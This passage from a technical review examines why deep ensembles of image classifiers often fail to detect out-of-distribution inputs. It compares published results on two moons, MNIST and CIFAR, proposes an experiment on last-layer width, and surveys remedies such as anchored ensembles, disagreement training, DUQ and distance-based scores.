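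These plots provide limited evidence about detection. In the first experiment, van Amersfoort and colleagues scaled the colours within each plot, so the colours show relative uncertainty. If an ensemble were 99.9% confident on the training data and 99% confident far away, the entropies would be 0.008 and 0.056. Both would look certain next to the boundary, where the entropy reaches 0.693, but a detector could still rank the distant points as more uncertain. The plots are good evidence that a fixed confidence threshold would fail, but they don't provide an AUROC.

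### Directions that the data cover

Another example from van Amersfoort and colleagues helps explain why ensemble members agree. Each input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional errors. It is debatable whether the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1000$ should count as OOD. A classifier should warn about such an extreme value if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but is right to ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet.

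An ensemble of linear classifiers would give no warning in either case. Because of the label errors, the training loss has a single best weight vector, and every member approaches it regardless of starting point. Chance patterns in the errors might make the best weight for $x_2$ equal to 0.03 instead of zero. At $x_2 = 1000$, that weight adds 30 to every member's logit, so all of them assign nearly all the probability to the same class. More training data would bring the weight closer to zero, but adding members would not help, because they are all trained on the same data.

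In the earlier example of one-unit encoders, members could disagree because one feature was always zero during training. When the feature varies, training determines its weight and the starting value has no lasting effect. Neural networks have many more solutions than linear classifiers, so they need not agree as closely. But the two crescents cover both directions of the plane, so they leave no direction completely unconstrained.

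### A widening band in a confident plane

Google PAIR's demonstration also uses two-dimensional points, but its band of uncertain predictions widens as the number of models grows, especially far from the data. This seems to contradict the two-moons results, but a simple case with straight boundaries shows that both descriptions can be true of the same ensemble.

Suppose that a vertical gap of width $g$ separates the two classes, and that the training points on each side extend over a height $h$. A straight boundary through the centre of the gap can tilt from the vertical by an angle $\varphi$ before it reaches a training point, where

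$$\tan\varphi = \frac{g}{h}.$$

At a distance $r$ above the centre, the possible boundaries cover a band of width $2rg/h$. This width is proportional to the distance, so the band always spans the same angle as seen from the data. Far away, the members can therefore disagree in at most a fraction $\varphi/90°$ of all directions.

| Gap divided by height | Largest tilt | Width of the band at a distance of ten heights | Directions in which members can disagree |
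|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 2 heights | 6% |
| 0.5 | 26.6° | 10 heights | 30% |
| 1 | 45° | 20 heights | 50% |

With the narrowest gap, the band at a distance of ten heights is 20 times as wide as the gap, yet all the members agree in 94% of directions. A close-up plot would show a widening band, while a plot of a larger area would show confident predictions everywhere except in a thin wedge.

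The crescents in the two-moons dataset lie close together and overlap when there is enough noise, which leaves little room for different boundaries. In Google PAIR's demonstration, users can move the training points. Dragging one blue point to the lower right affects models with straight boundaries very differently from models with bent ones. Even in two dimensions, then, how much models disagree depends on the position of the data and on the architecture.

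### Low-dimensional data in a larger space

In *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on three datasets. Their main finding was that ensembles do better when the data leave part of the input space unused. The datasets were two moons, MNIST, and clusters along a straight line in the plane. The clusters served as a simple model of natural images, which occupy a low-dimensional part of pixel space.

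On the two moons dataset, the ensemble was somewhat more uncertain outside the data, but its members learned a simple boundary and it detected hand-placed OOD points poorly. On the line dataset, an ensemble of 20 networks, each with two hidden layers of 20 units, produced varied boundaries and was uncertain on every side of the data. On MNIST, all six methods were much more uncertain about Fashion-MNIST clothing than about digits.

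A linear classifier shows how much an unused direction can matter. Suppose every ensemble member has a weight of 4 on the first feature and a random, zero-mean weight on the second. If the second feature never varies in the training data, training leaves its weight at the initial spread, say a standard deviation of 1. About 34% of members then predict the opposite class from the rest on the OOD input (1, 10). If the training data vary in both directions and training reduces the spread to 0.1, the share falls to about 0.003%.

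Penrod and colleagues also measured the same trained models' accuracy on test points shifted either along the line, where the training data lie, or away from it. All the methods were about equally vulnerable to shifts along the line. The ensemble tended to withstand shifts away from it, because a point that crossed one member's boundary often stayed on the correct side of the other members' boundaries.

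"Low-dimensional" can therefore describe two opposite situations. Ensemble members have little freedom to differ when the input space itself has few dimensions, but more when the data have few dimensions and lie inside a larger space. Anyone claiming that ensembles fail in low dimensions has to specify which situation they mean.

The three datasets differ in more than dimension, however. The clusters on the line have a different shape from the crescents, and many boundaries can divide separate clusters whatever the dimension. MNIST has ten classes instead of two, and its ensemble had 30 convolutional members. Penrod and colleagues report the OOD results as plots and levels of uncertainty, not as AUROCs. They conclude that uncertainty generally suffices to detect OOD inputs when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. Photographs fit that description, but the four-member ImageNet ensemble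 of Fang and colleagues missed most of the unfamiliar images, so the conclusion is too optimistic for photographs.

### From the plane to images

Pearce and colleagues argue that classifiers fail on two-dimensional problems because those problems are so simple. One reason is that two coordinates offer almost no features to extract. The last hidden layer therefore transforms the input only trivially and does not filter out unfamiliar points, whereas with images it often does.

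The other reason is that the most obvious way to create an outlier in the plane is to move a training point further from the origin, which makes a ReLU network more confident. The equivalent for a handwritten digit is to brighten its pixels, and it is doubtful whether such an image should count as OOD.

This reply concerns single networks and only partly applies to ensembles. If every member is less confident about an unfamiliar image, the average is less confident too, even if the members agree. But the reply doesn't explain why members would disagree more on images than in the plane. Van Amersfoort and colleagues conjecture that complex data let members differ more while still fitting the training set. In their tests with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the AUROC rose from 90.6% for one network to 93.3% for five, 94.1% for ten and 94.2% for fifteen. With Fashion-MNIST as the familiar data and MNIST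 as the OOD data, it rose from 84.3% for one network to 86.1% for five. These gains are consistent with the conjecture, but also with Xia and Bouganis's explanation that averaging cancels the errors of several imperfect detectors.

Either way, results on two moons don't reliably indicate how ensembles perform on images. Tiulpin and Blaschko also trained ordinary 11-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and scored them by mutual information. The mean AUROC over ten OOD datasets was between 92% and 95%, depending on the architecture. The two-dimensional results may be more relevant to classifiers that use only a few measurements, since these can realistically receive values far outside the usual range. Ulmer and Cinà had such a case in mind when they studied patients' records.

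### The missing test of layer width

A brief literature search found no experiment that varies both the width of the last hidden layer and the number of ensemble members while measuring confidence or AUROC on OOD inputs.

Kirsch's MNIST experiment comes close to showing whether width affects the gain from averaging, but Kirsch changed the width of both hidden layers together and kept the number of ensemble members fixed in that comparison. The narrowest layer had 32 units, so the experiment didn't cover the range from two to about five dimensions, where crowding becomes severe.

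Fort, Cubuk and colleagues studied both width and ensemble size, but they measured the dimension of the confident regions that an optimiser can reach in pixel space. Ensembling lowered this dimension, and extra width tended to raise it. They suggest that ensembling may differ from other improvements because it combines networks from separate basins of the loss landscape. However, the size of these regions is a poor guide to how well a model detects natural OOD images, and narrowing a whole network is different from narrowing only its last hidden layer.

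### A last hidden layer with two units

LeNet++, a digit classifier, has only two units in its last hidden layer, so its representations can be plotted directly. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained it on MNIST and then gave it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Many characters had representations that overlapped with those of digits, and the network assigned most characters a high probability of being some digit.

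The filtering effect that Pearce and colleagues describe was present even in this narrow layer. The digits' representations averaged 94.9 in length, compared with 32.3 for unknown inputs. But the shorter representations were still long enough to produce high confidence. If a digit's two largest logits differ by 15, a representation a third as long in the same direction has a difference of 5, which still gives the leading class a probability of 99.3% if the other classes are negligible. The average entropy was 0.318 for unknown inputs and 0.015 for digits. A 90% to 10% split between two classes has about the same entropy as the average unknown input, while ten equally likely digits would have an entropy of 2.303.

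Detection was still possible despite high confidence. Dhamija and colleagues set thresholds on the highest probability so that the network accepted a chosen share of unknown inputs, then measured the share of digits that it both accepted and classified correctly.

| Unknown inputs | Digits kept when 0.1% of unknown inputs pass | When 1% pass | When 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari characters | 0% | 7.8% | 90.1% |
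| NotMNIST letters | 34.0% | 49.5% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 86.2% | 92.9% | 96.4% |

If a user allows the network to accept 10% of the Devanagari characters, it keeps 90% of the digits. At a limit of 1%, it rejects nearly all the digits, because fewer than 8% of them score as high as the most confident characters. Rounding may contribute to this, since Pearce and colleagues found that softmax probabilities sometimes round to exactly 1 for both familiar and OOD inputs, and a threshold can't separate tied scores.

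The results show that a network with a two-dimensional last hidden layer can be very confident about unknown inputs. They don't show that the narrow layer was the cause, because the network wasn't compared with a wider but otherwise identical one, although crowding ten classes into a plane is a plausible reason. Dhamija and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 with 1,024 features on CIFAR-10. With a threshold that accepted 10% of SVHN images, it kept only 64.7% of the familiar images, less than LeNet++ kept in any of its tests at the same limit. However, the ResNet-18's classification task was much harder, so its lower result isn't evidence in favour of narrow layers.

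The experiment also doesn't show whether several such networks would misclassify a character as the same digit. One observation suggests they may differ. When Dhamija and colleagues trained LeNet++ to give low confidence to a set of inputs known to belong to none of its classes, the random starting weights affected which of their two training methods worked better. They suggest that the narrow layer may be responsible. If so, narrow layers could make separately trained members differ more on unknown inputs, which would make averaging more useful. But a change in the ranking of two methods is weak evidence about which classes individual networks predict.

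### Compressing a wide layer

Training can make representations more compact without changing the layer's width. Centre loss does this by penalising the distance between each training representation and the centre of its class. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this penalty. The out-of-distribution detector combined an input's distance from the class clusters, its similarity to the class averages and the entropy of the prediction.

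| | With centre loss | Without centre loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| AUROC, SVHN | 91.6% | 93.7% |
| AUROC, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| AUROC, random noise | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean AUROC | 93.7% | 94.8% |

Centre loss slightly raised accuracy and lowered the AUROC on every OOD dataset. Ray suggests that tight clusters distort the pattern of variation that distance scores rely on, or make inputs between clusters harder to detect. But the 1.2-point difference comes from one seed, and five runs with centre loss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so chance could account for much of it. The detector had also trained on other SVHN images and on random noise as examples of OOD inputs, so only CIFAR-100 tested it on an unfamiliar source.

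It is also unclear how much centre loss changes the effective dimension, because ten tight clusters can still span nine dimensions. Ray reports that in initial experiments the strongest direction contained 54.9% of the variance in the features, which limits the effective dimension to at most $1/0.549^2 \approx 3.3$, even in a layer with hundreds of units. A standard image classifier can thus have a very low effective dimension without a narrow layer, so the question about averaging is relevant to ordinary networks. The centre-loss comparison is not evidence on that question, because it used single networks and a score based mainly on distances. An ensemble whose members all had compact representations might still detect OOD images well if the members placed the same image in different clusters.

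### Members that share an encoder

In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles with a shared encoder on ImageNet. They froze most of a large pretrained vision transformer and trained five versions of its last two layers, one for each member. In some ensembles, the members differed only in their random seeds. In others, they also differed in their training settings. A third kind was trained with a reward for disagreement on difficult training images.

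They gave each image two scores. The first was the usual maximum averaged probability. The second was the sum, over all classes, of the highest probability any member gave that class. This sum is 1 if all members give the same probabilities and 5 if five members are each certain of a different class. The table gives AUROCs for two OOD datasets.

| Members | Score | OpenImages | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
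| One network | Maximum probability | 90.9% | 95.8% |
| Five seeds | Averaged probability | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| Five seeds | Disagreement | 58.9% | 59.2% |
| Five training settings | Averaged probability | 92.3% | 96.9% |
| Five training settings | Disagreement | 88.9% | 92.6% |
| Five members rewarded for disagreeing | Averaged probability | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Five members rewarded for disagreeing | Disagreement | 94.1% | 97.7% |

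When the members differed only in their seeds, averaging them gained almost nothing, and their disagreement was barely better than chance as a signal. The five members chose an average of only 1.23 different classes for each OpenImages photograph. This is the clearest experimental case where averaging fails because the members are too similar. Their similarity seems to come from the shared encoder and similar training, since using different training settings on the same encoder made disagreement a much better signal.

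Rubinstein and colleagues also compared training only the last layer of each member with training the last two. For ensembles rewarded for disagreeing, training one layer instead of two lowered the AUROC from 94.1% to 92.8% on OpenImages and from 97.7% to 96.4% on iNaturalist. They suggest that the reward works less well on a single linear layer because its training problem is convex, so the members tend towards similar weights.

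This comparison changed the number of trained layers, not their width or effective dimension. With two trained layers, each member can compute its own final representation, so the result is consistent with the argument that members must be able to differ before the last layer. The AUROCs match those for the disagreement score in the main results, so they don't measure the effect on averaged confidence. The comparison also lists nearly equal accuracies, 85.2% and 85.3%, but the main results give 82.9% for the two-layer ensemble with the same AUROCs. The accuracies therefore seem to come from differently trained ensembles, and the detectors may not have been equally accurate.

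*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) likewise finds that linear members on one frozen encoder can collapse to the same function, and attributes this to their shared gradients. Making the members' outputs less correlated restored much of a deep ensemble's diversity, but the effect on detection depended on the quality of the encoder's features.

### An experiment that would settle the question

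A decisive experiment has to separate two possible effects of a narrow layer. It could make each member more confident about OOD inputs, or it could make the members choose the same class more often. For two members, the size of the shared high-confidence region is the product of two shares that an experiment can measure:

$$P(\text{both confident, same class}) = P(\text{both confident}) \times P(\text{same class} \mid \text{both confident}).$$

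Crowding in a narrow layer should raise the first factor. The claim that low dimension makes members agree is about the second. With invented figures, the possible results could look like this:

| | Both confident | Same class when both confident | Shared high-confidence region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide layer | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Narrow layer, more confidence only | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Narrow layer, more confidence and more agreement | 30% | 90% | 27% |

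The ensemble would make more confident mistakes in both narrow cases, but its members would agree more on the class only in the last case.

A suitable experiment would start with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, whose encoder has 512 outputs, and insert a linear layer with $d$ units between the encoder and the logits. One would train networks with $d$ equal to 2, 3, 5, 9, 32 and 512. Nine units are enough to express any probabilities that a direct connection from the 512 outputs could produce, because adding the same number to all ten logits does not change the softmax. With nine or more units, any effect of width must therefore come from how the networks train. With fewer than nine, the layer also restricts which predictions are possible.

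Each width needs about 20 networks from different seeds, which form four separate ensembles of five. Reusing networks in several ensembles would make the results look more stable than they are. Zamyatin and colleagues trained a single ResNet-18 in 15 minutes, so training all 120 networks would take about 30 hours on similar hardware.

Narrow networks will probably be less accurate, and accuracy affects both confidence and disagreement, so the experimenter has to match the members' accuracy across widths, for example to within 0.2 points. Stopping the wider networks early would achieve this but would also reduce neural collapse. A second version of the experiment should instead use smaller encoders for the wider networks and train all the networks equally long. Choosing a temperature for each member on familiar validation images, so that its average confidence equals its accuracy, would also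 help.

The main outcome is the gain from averaging at each width,

$$G(d, M) = A(d, M) - A(d, 1),$$

where $A(d,M)$ is the AUROC of an ensemble with $M$ members and a last hidden layer of $d$ units. If low dimension weakens averaging, $G$ should fall as $d$ gets smaller, even at the same accuracy. A fall in $A(d,1)$ alone would mean that narrow layers harm individual networks. The OOD data should include CIFAR-100, because an easy dataset on which one network already has an AUROC near 100% leaves no room for averaging to help. The experimenter should also report the share of OOD images with an average confidence above 95%, since confidence can rise without changing the ranking.

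The experiment should also test ensembles of five heads on one shared encoder at each width. If the gain disappears only for these ensembles, the cause is the shared representation. If it also disappears for members with separate encoders, the low-dimension claim holds for deep ensembles themselves. Measuring the effective dimension separately on familiar and OOD images would show whether the added layer changed it. This check is needed because a 512-unit layer may already have an effective dimension below ten.

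Repeating the experiment with 100 training classes would test whether the critical width depends on the number of classes. Separating 100 classes equally requires 99 dimensions, compared with nine for ten classes, but the theory of Jiang and colleagues suggests that far fewer are enough to avoid severe crowding.

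## What can be done when plain averaging fails?

The right remedy depends on why the average stays confident. If the members agree too much, training can be changed to preserve or create differences between them. If confidence doesn't fall as inputs get farther from the training data, a distance-based last layer can replace the softmax. If every member has discarded the features that distinguish an OOD input, only a different representation can help. Several remedies beat ordinary ensembles in published tests, but part of the gain often comes from another change made at the same time.

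### Anchoring each member to its own random weights

Ordinary weight decay pulls every member's weights towards zero, which removes random differences in directions that the training data don't constrain. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, instead pull each member towards its own random point. For member $m$, they draw an anchor $a_{m,i}$ for each weight $\theta_i$ from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_i^2$, usually centred on zero. The member then minimises

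$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{(\theta_i - a_{m,i})^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right],$$

where $\ell_n$ is the cross-entropy on training example $n$. A weight that doesn't affect the training loss ends at its anchor, so it still differs between members after long training.

For such weights, the spread between members equals the exact Bayesian uncertainty, at least in the simplified setting the paper analyses. For weights that the data do constrain, the spread is usually too small. For example, if a single weight has a prior variance of 1 and the data reduce its exact variance to 0.25, the anchored members have a variance of only $0.25^2 = 0.0625$. Anchoring preserves the spread well in directions the data leave unused, but helps less when the data cover every direction.

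The table shows how often ensembles of five small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST gave some class a probability of at least 90%.

| Training | Accuracy | Training data | CIFAR images | MNIST digits | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 89.0% | 73.3% | 30.1% | 10.4% | 4.5% |
| Decay towards zero | 87.8% | 63.4% | 11.5% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Decay towards anchors | 88.0% | 63.1% | 6.5% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

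Anchoring reduced confidence on all three kinds of OOD input while leaving it almost unchanged on the training data. But decay towards zero did slightly better on the OOD images most similar to the training data, where 42.9% of its predictions were confident, compared with 45.2% for anchoring. Anchoring needs little more computation than an ordinary ensemble, but it requires choosing the variances $\sigma_i^2$.

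The main objection to anchoring is that its benefit may not carry over to other settings. When de Mathelin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 91.0% on SVHN and 86.5% on CIFAR-100, each only 0.1 points above an ordinary ensemble. Their ensemble members were small networks on top of one pretrained encoder, so anchoring could not produce different encoders.

### Making the weights large

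Anti-regularised training does the opposite of weight decay. De Mathelin and colleagues add a reward for large weights, but only while the training loss is acceptable:

$$\ell(\theta) - \frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\log\theta_k^2, \qquad \lambda = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \ell(\theta)\le\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights. The training algorithm checks the loss after each batch and switches the reward off whenever the loss exceeds $\tau$. In the paper's regression tests, $\tau$ is 1.25 times an ordinary ensemble's validation loss. As the paper's theorem for linear models suggests, the largest weights tend to multiply features that barely vary in the training data.

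To make the method work for classifiers, they removed the softmax and trained with squared error. The AUROCs below separate the effect of this change from the effect of the large weights.

| Five-member ensemble | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | Fashion-MNIST against CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, cross-entropy | 62.7% | 89.7% | 90.9% | 86.4% |
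| Ordinary, squared error | 93.0% | 96.5% | 85.9% | 77.7% |
| Anti-regularised, squared error | 97.4% | 97.7% | 92.6% | 82.7% |

On MNIST, changing the loss and score accounted for about 30 of the 35 points gained. The new score measures how far the outputs are from the ideal of 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. An output of 5 is therefore a warning, whereas a softmax would turn a logit of 5 into high confidence if the other logits were near zero. The score can flag extrapolation even if all the members agree. Large weights improved every result further, but not enough to match the ordinary ensemble on CIFAR-100.

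The method works best in fully connected networks, because convolutional layers have fewer weights that can grow without affecting familiar inputs. The method lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 89.2% to 87.2%. In a regression test that counted vehicles in traffic images, it reduced the negative log-likelihood on unfamiliar cameras from 6.04 to 3.64, but did not reduce it for images blurred by raindrops.

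### Asking for disagreement away from the training data

Rewarding disagreement on the training data often harms large networks, but one can reward it elsewhere. When Tiulpin and Blaschko train member $k$, they add the following term to the usual loss and weight decay:

$$\log\sum_{j<k}\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma}{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\|f_k(x)-f_j(x)\|^2\right).$$

The functions $f_j$ are the outputs of earlier members, $M$ is the ensemble size, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the reward. The points $x$ come from a normal distribution with five times the variance of the training data in each input dimension. The sum depends mainly on the most similar earlier member, so the new member's reward increases most when it moves away from that one. For example, if the scaled squared distances to two earlier members are 1 and 5, the closer one contributes 98% of the sum.

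With 11-member ensembles trained on CIFAR-100, the mean AUROC over ten OOD datasets rose from 79% to 88% for a 164-layer ResNet, and from 86% to 90% for a Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary ensembles already did well, the gains were one to three points. Training took 1.75 to 1.9 times as long when both methods ran sequentially, and the members can't train in parallel as they can in an ordinary ensemble.

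These averages may overstate the benefit for photographs. Four of the ten OOD datasets were artificial noise or random blobs, which resemble the random points used in training more than photographs do. Tiulpin and Blaschko also scored both methods by mutual information, which increases with the disagreement their method is trained to produce. Comparing their method with the entropy of an ordinary ensemble's average prediction would be a stronger test.

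*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) uses real inputs instead of random points. Suppose a hospital collects a week's unlabelled X-rays, most showing known diseases and some showing a new one. The method works as follows.

1. Start from a classifier trained on the known diseases.
2. For each new member, choose a different known disease and give that label to the whole unlabelled batch.
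3. Continue training on the original data and the artificially labelled batch together.
4. Stop when accuracy on familiar validation images is highest.
5. Flag images on which the members' probabilities differ most.

Familiar images in the batch resemble correctly labelled training images, so a network takes longer to learn false labels for them than for images of the new disease, which have no correctly labelled counterparts. If training stops early, the members therefore disagree mostly on the new disease. Țifrea and colleagues prove this for a network with one hidden layer when the data form well-separated clusters.

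Another experiment used five CIFAR-10 classes for training and treated the other five as OOD. Three small ResNets had an AUROC of 89%, compared with 80% for an ordinary five-member ensemble. On a similar split of CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 78% to 81%. The additional training took about five minutes on two GPUs.

Much of the CIFAR-10 gain came simply from having the unlabelled batch. A single classifier trained to distinguish that batch from the training data reached 85% on CIFAR-10 but only 66% on CIFAR-100. Half the images in each batch were OOD, a much larger share than is likely in many applications. The method can't detect the first example of a new class as it arrives, so it suits periodic checks better than immediate decisions.

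### Training members on different objectives

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) train the ensemble members on different tasks. One member learns to predict class labels with cross-entropy. Another uses SimCLR to learn similar representations for two altered copies of the same image, without labels. A third uses supervised contrastive training, which brings the representations of images in the same class together and separates those of different classes.

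Xu and colleagues first tested how much separately trained encoders differ. They fitted a linear map from one network's representations to another's, then measured how consistently it matched each image to itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two ResNet-18 networks trained with cross-entropy scored 0.86, while a pair in which one used cross-entropy and the other supervised contrastive training scored about 0.2. Encoders trained from different seeds may therefore learn much the same features, even if their individual units don't correspond.

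One method for OOD detection averages the networks' representations and measures the distance to nearby training examples. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Networks | Mean of five OOD datasets | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One, cross-entropy | 94.2% | 88.7% |
| Three, cross-entropy | 94.6% | 89.2% |
| One, supervised contrastive | 97.9% | 92.6% |
| Three, supervised contrastive | 98.1% | 92.5% |
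| One trained on each objective | 98.7% | 94.5% |

Most of the improvement over an ensemble of three cross-entropy networks came from contrastive training rather than from mixing objectives. A single supervised contrastive network outperformed that ensemble. Mixing objectives still added two points on CIFAR-100, where three supervised contrastive networks did no better than one.

The choice of score also matters. Using the maximum probability instead of distances, the mixed ensemble averaged 92.4% on the five datasets, compared with 90.9% for a single ordinary network. Changing the objectives modestly improves confidence-based detection, but the best results require a different score. Each objective also needs its own training procedure.

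### Separating heads on one encoder

When computation is limited, one can try to make several heads on a shared encoder disagree. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* gives each head a small vector of activations before its class scores. If $Z$ contains the centred activations of all $K$ heads on $N$ examples, with $D$ activations per head, the added penalty is

$$\frac{1}{KD}\left\|\frac{1}{N}Z^{\top}Z-I\right\|_F^2.$$

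It is zero when every activation has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The table compares two detectors that need no extra heads with 32 heads on a frozen ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The score for the 32 heads is mutual information. The OOD datasets similar to CIFAR-10 are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the distant ones contain digits, house numbers and textures.

| Detector | AUROC, similar data | AUROC, distant data |
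|---|---|---|
| One head, maximum probability | 85.9% | 90.9% |
| 32 ordinary heads | 81.2% | 85.8% |
| 32 heads with covariance penalty | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| Distance to nearby training features | 88.7% | 93.4% |

The penalty recovered most of the detection performance lost because the heads were similar, but detection was still only about as good as using the original network's confidence. When the penalty was too strong, the AUROCs fell to 76.5% and 83.3%.

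On a weaker encoder, more disagreement between heads made detection worse. The covariance penalty raised the variance between heads about 170-fold compared with ten heads whose weight vectors were kept nearly perpendicular, but it lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 67.9% to 60.5%. The method's main advantage is that it runs the encoder only once, which avoids most of the computation a deep ensemble needs.

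A very narrow representation limits this method further. If the heads' activations are linear functions of $r$ features, at most $r$ of them can vary and be uncorrelated with each other. A wide layer with low effective dimension is less restrictive, because large weights can amplify features that vary only slightly. The experiments used between 128 and 768 features, so they don't show how well the penalty works with only a few.

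### Making confidence fall with distance

Deterministic uncertainty quantification, or DUQ, replaces the softmax with distances to class centres. For each class $c$, van Amersfoort and colleagues compute

$$K_c(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c z(x)-e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $e_c$ is the class centre, $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the length of $e_c$, and $\sigma$ sets the distance scale. The class with the highest value wins, and a low maximum signals uncertainty. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.1. An average squared difference of 0.01 per coordinate gives a value of 0.61, while 0.09 gives 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values need not sum to one, so all of them can be low.

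DUQ trains each value towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and updates the centres with a running average of the training representations. It also needs to stop the encoder from mapping unfamiliar inputs onto a centre. For this, it adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\left\|\nabla_x\sum_c K_c(x)\right\|^2-1\right)^2,$$

which discourages the output from changing too little or too much as the input changes.

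On the two moons dataset, DUQ was confident only near the training data. A single DUQ network trained on Fashion-MNIST distinguished Fashion-MNIST from MNIST with an AUROC of 95.5%, compared with 86.1% for a five-member ensemble. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the out-of-distribution set, DUQ's AUROC was 92.7%, slightly below the ensemble's 93.3%. Without the gradient penalty, DUQ's AUROC on this second task fell to 86.1%, although its classification accuracy was one percentage point higher.

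DUQ took almost as long to train as an ensemble of five ordinary networks (103 seconds per epoch against 105), but it made predictions about four times faster.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative. At each input, the penalty controls how the output changes along only one direction, the gradient. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 directions perpendicular to that gradient, and small changes along any of them can leave the output unchanged. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out feature collapse.

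Another approach puts a Gaussian process in the last layer, as in the method called SNGP. A Gaussian process makes predictions from an input's similarity to training points, and becomes more uncertain as that similarity falls. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training point $z_1$, a prior variance of 1 and length scale $\ell$, the variance of the output at $z$ is

$$v(z)=1-\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-z_1\|^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

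It is zero at the training point, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$, and almost 1 at $3\ell$. The mean output returns to zero, so a two-class prediction returns to 50%.

This works only if unfamiliar inputs remain distant after encoding. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* expresses the requirement as

$$L_{\text{low}}\|x-x'\| \le \|z(x)-z(x')\| \le L_{\text{high}}\|x-x'\|.$$

Spectral normalisation, which limits the strength of each layer, provides the upper bound. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help with the lower bound. In a small CIFAR-10 network, combining the two raised the AUROC of a shared-encoder ensemble on SVHN from 67.6% to 73.7%. That experiment tested the encoder without a Gaussian process.

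A narrow layer can't satisfy the lower bound with a positive $L_{\text{low}}$ for all possible inputs, because any continuous map from many dimensions to fewer gives some different inputs the same representation. The bound may still hold for realistic images, which occupy a much smaller part of the space, but this needs testing. Preserving pixel-space distances can also force an encoder to keep differences that are irrelevant to the task.

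### When every member has lost the information

No way of combining outputs can recover information that every member has discarded. Suppose that an OOD input $x'$ has the same representation as a familiar input $x$ in each of $M$ members. For any combining rule $g$,

$$g\big(z_1(x'),\ldots,z_M(x')\big)=g\big(z_1(x),\ldots,z_M(x)\big).$$

This applies equally to an average, a vote, mutual information or a trained classifier.

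Sometimes the members' representations together contain the information needed to detect an OOD input, but averaging the predictions discards it. For example, the one-unit encoders described earlier compute $z_1=a+0.8b$ and $z_2=a-0.5b$, with $b=0$ throughout training. For an OOD input with $a=20$ and $b=10$, the logits are 28 and 15, so both members are nearly certain of class A, and so is their average. But the difference between the logits is $1.3b$, which gives $b=(28-15)/1.3=10$. A density fitted to both representations jointly could flag this input, because the two logits were always equal in training. If neither encoder used $b$, no rule based on their representations could detect that it had changed.

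Pretraining on a larger and more varied dataset can teach an encoder features that the original classification task doesn't require. But Țifrea and colleagues found that large transformers pretrained on ImageNet detected new classes well only when the images resembled the pretraining data. The models did poorly on unseen types of clothing and house numbers and on X-rays of unknown diseases. Starting all members from the same pretrained encoder can also make them more similar, so pretraining may improve each member while reducing the gain from averaging.

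### Earlier layers and unused directions

Features missing from the last hidden layer may still be present earlier. Ray joins 128 features from an early part of a ResNet-18 with 512 from the end, scales the vectors to length 1, and measures the distance to each class cluster:

$$D(h)=\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k).$$

Here $h$ is the joined vector, $\mu_k$ is the average for class $k$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within classes. Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where familiar data vary little. A deviation of 0.1 adds 1 to the distance if the variance in that direction is 0.01, but 100 if it is 0.0001. The score can therefore detect an input that deviates outside the few directions in which familiar data mostly vary.

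Without centre loss, Ray's detector had a mean AUROC of 94.8%, compared with 88.3% for an ensemble of five ordinary ResNet-18 networks. The detector trained in under 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Unlike the ensemble, however, it was trained on examples of SVHN and noise. Ray also scored the ensemble by the variance between its members instead of their averaged confidence. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the earlier layer contributed.

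A density score computed from the last layer alone isn't reliably better than confidence at detecting OOD inputs. In the ResNet-18 comparison from *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, a distance score of this kind had an AUROC of 82.0% on OOD data similar to the training data, compared with 85.9% for the maximum probability. On more distant data, the distance score was slightly better, at 92.0% compared with 90.9%.

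The same paper also tests a score based directly on unused directions. It learns a set of perpendicular directions in which familiar representations have small components, then measures how much of an input's representation lies in them:

$$S(x)=\frac{\|C^{\top}z(x)\|}{\|z(x)\|}.$$

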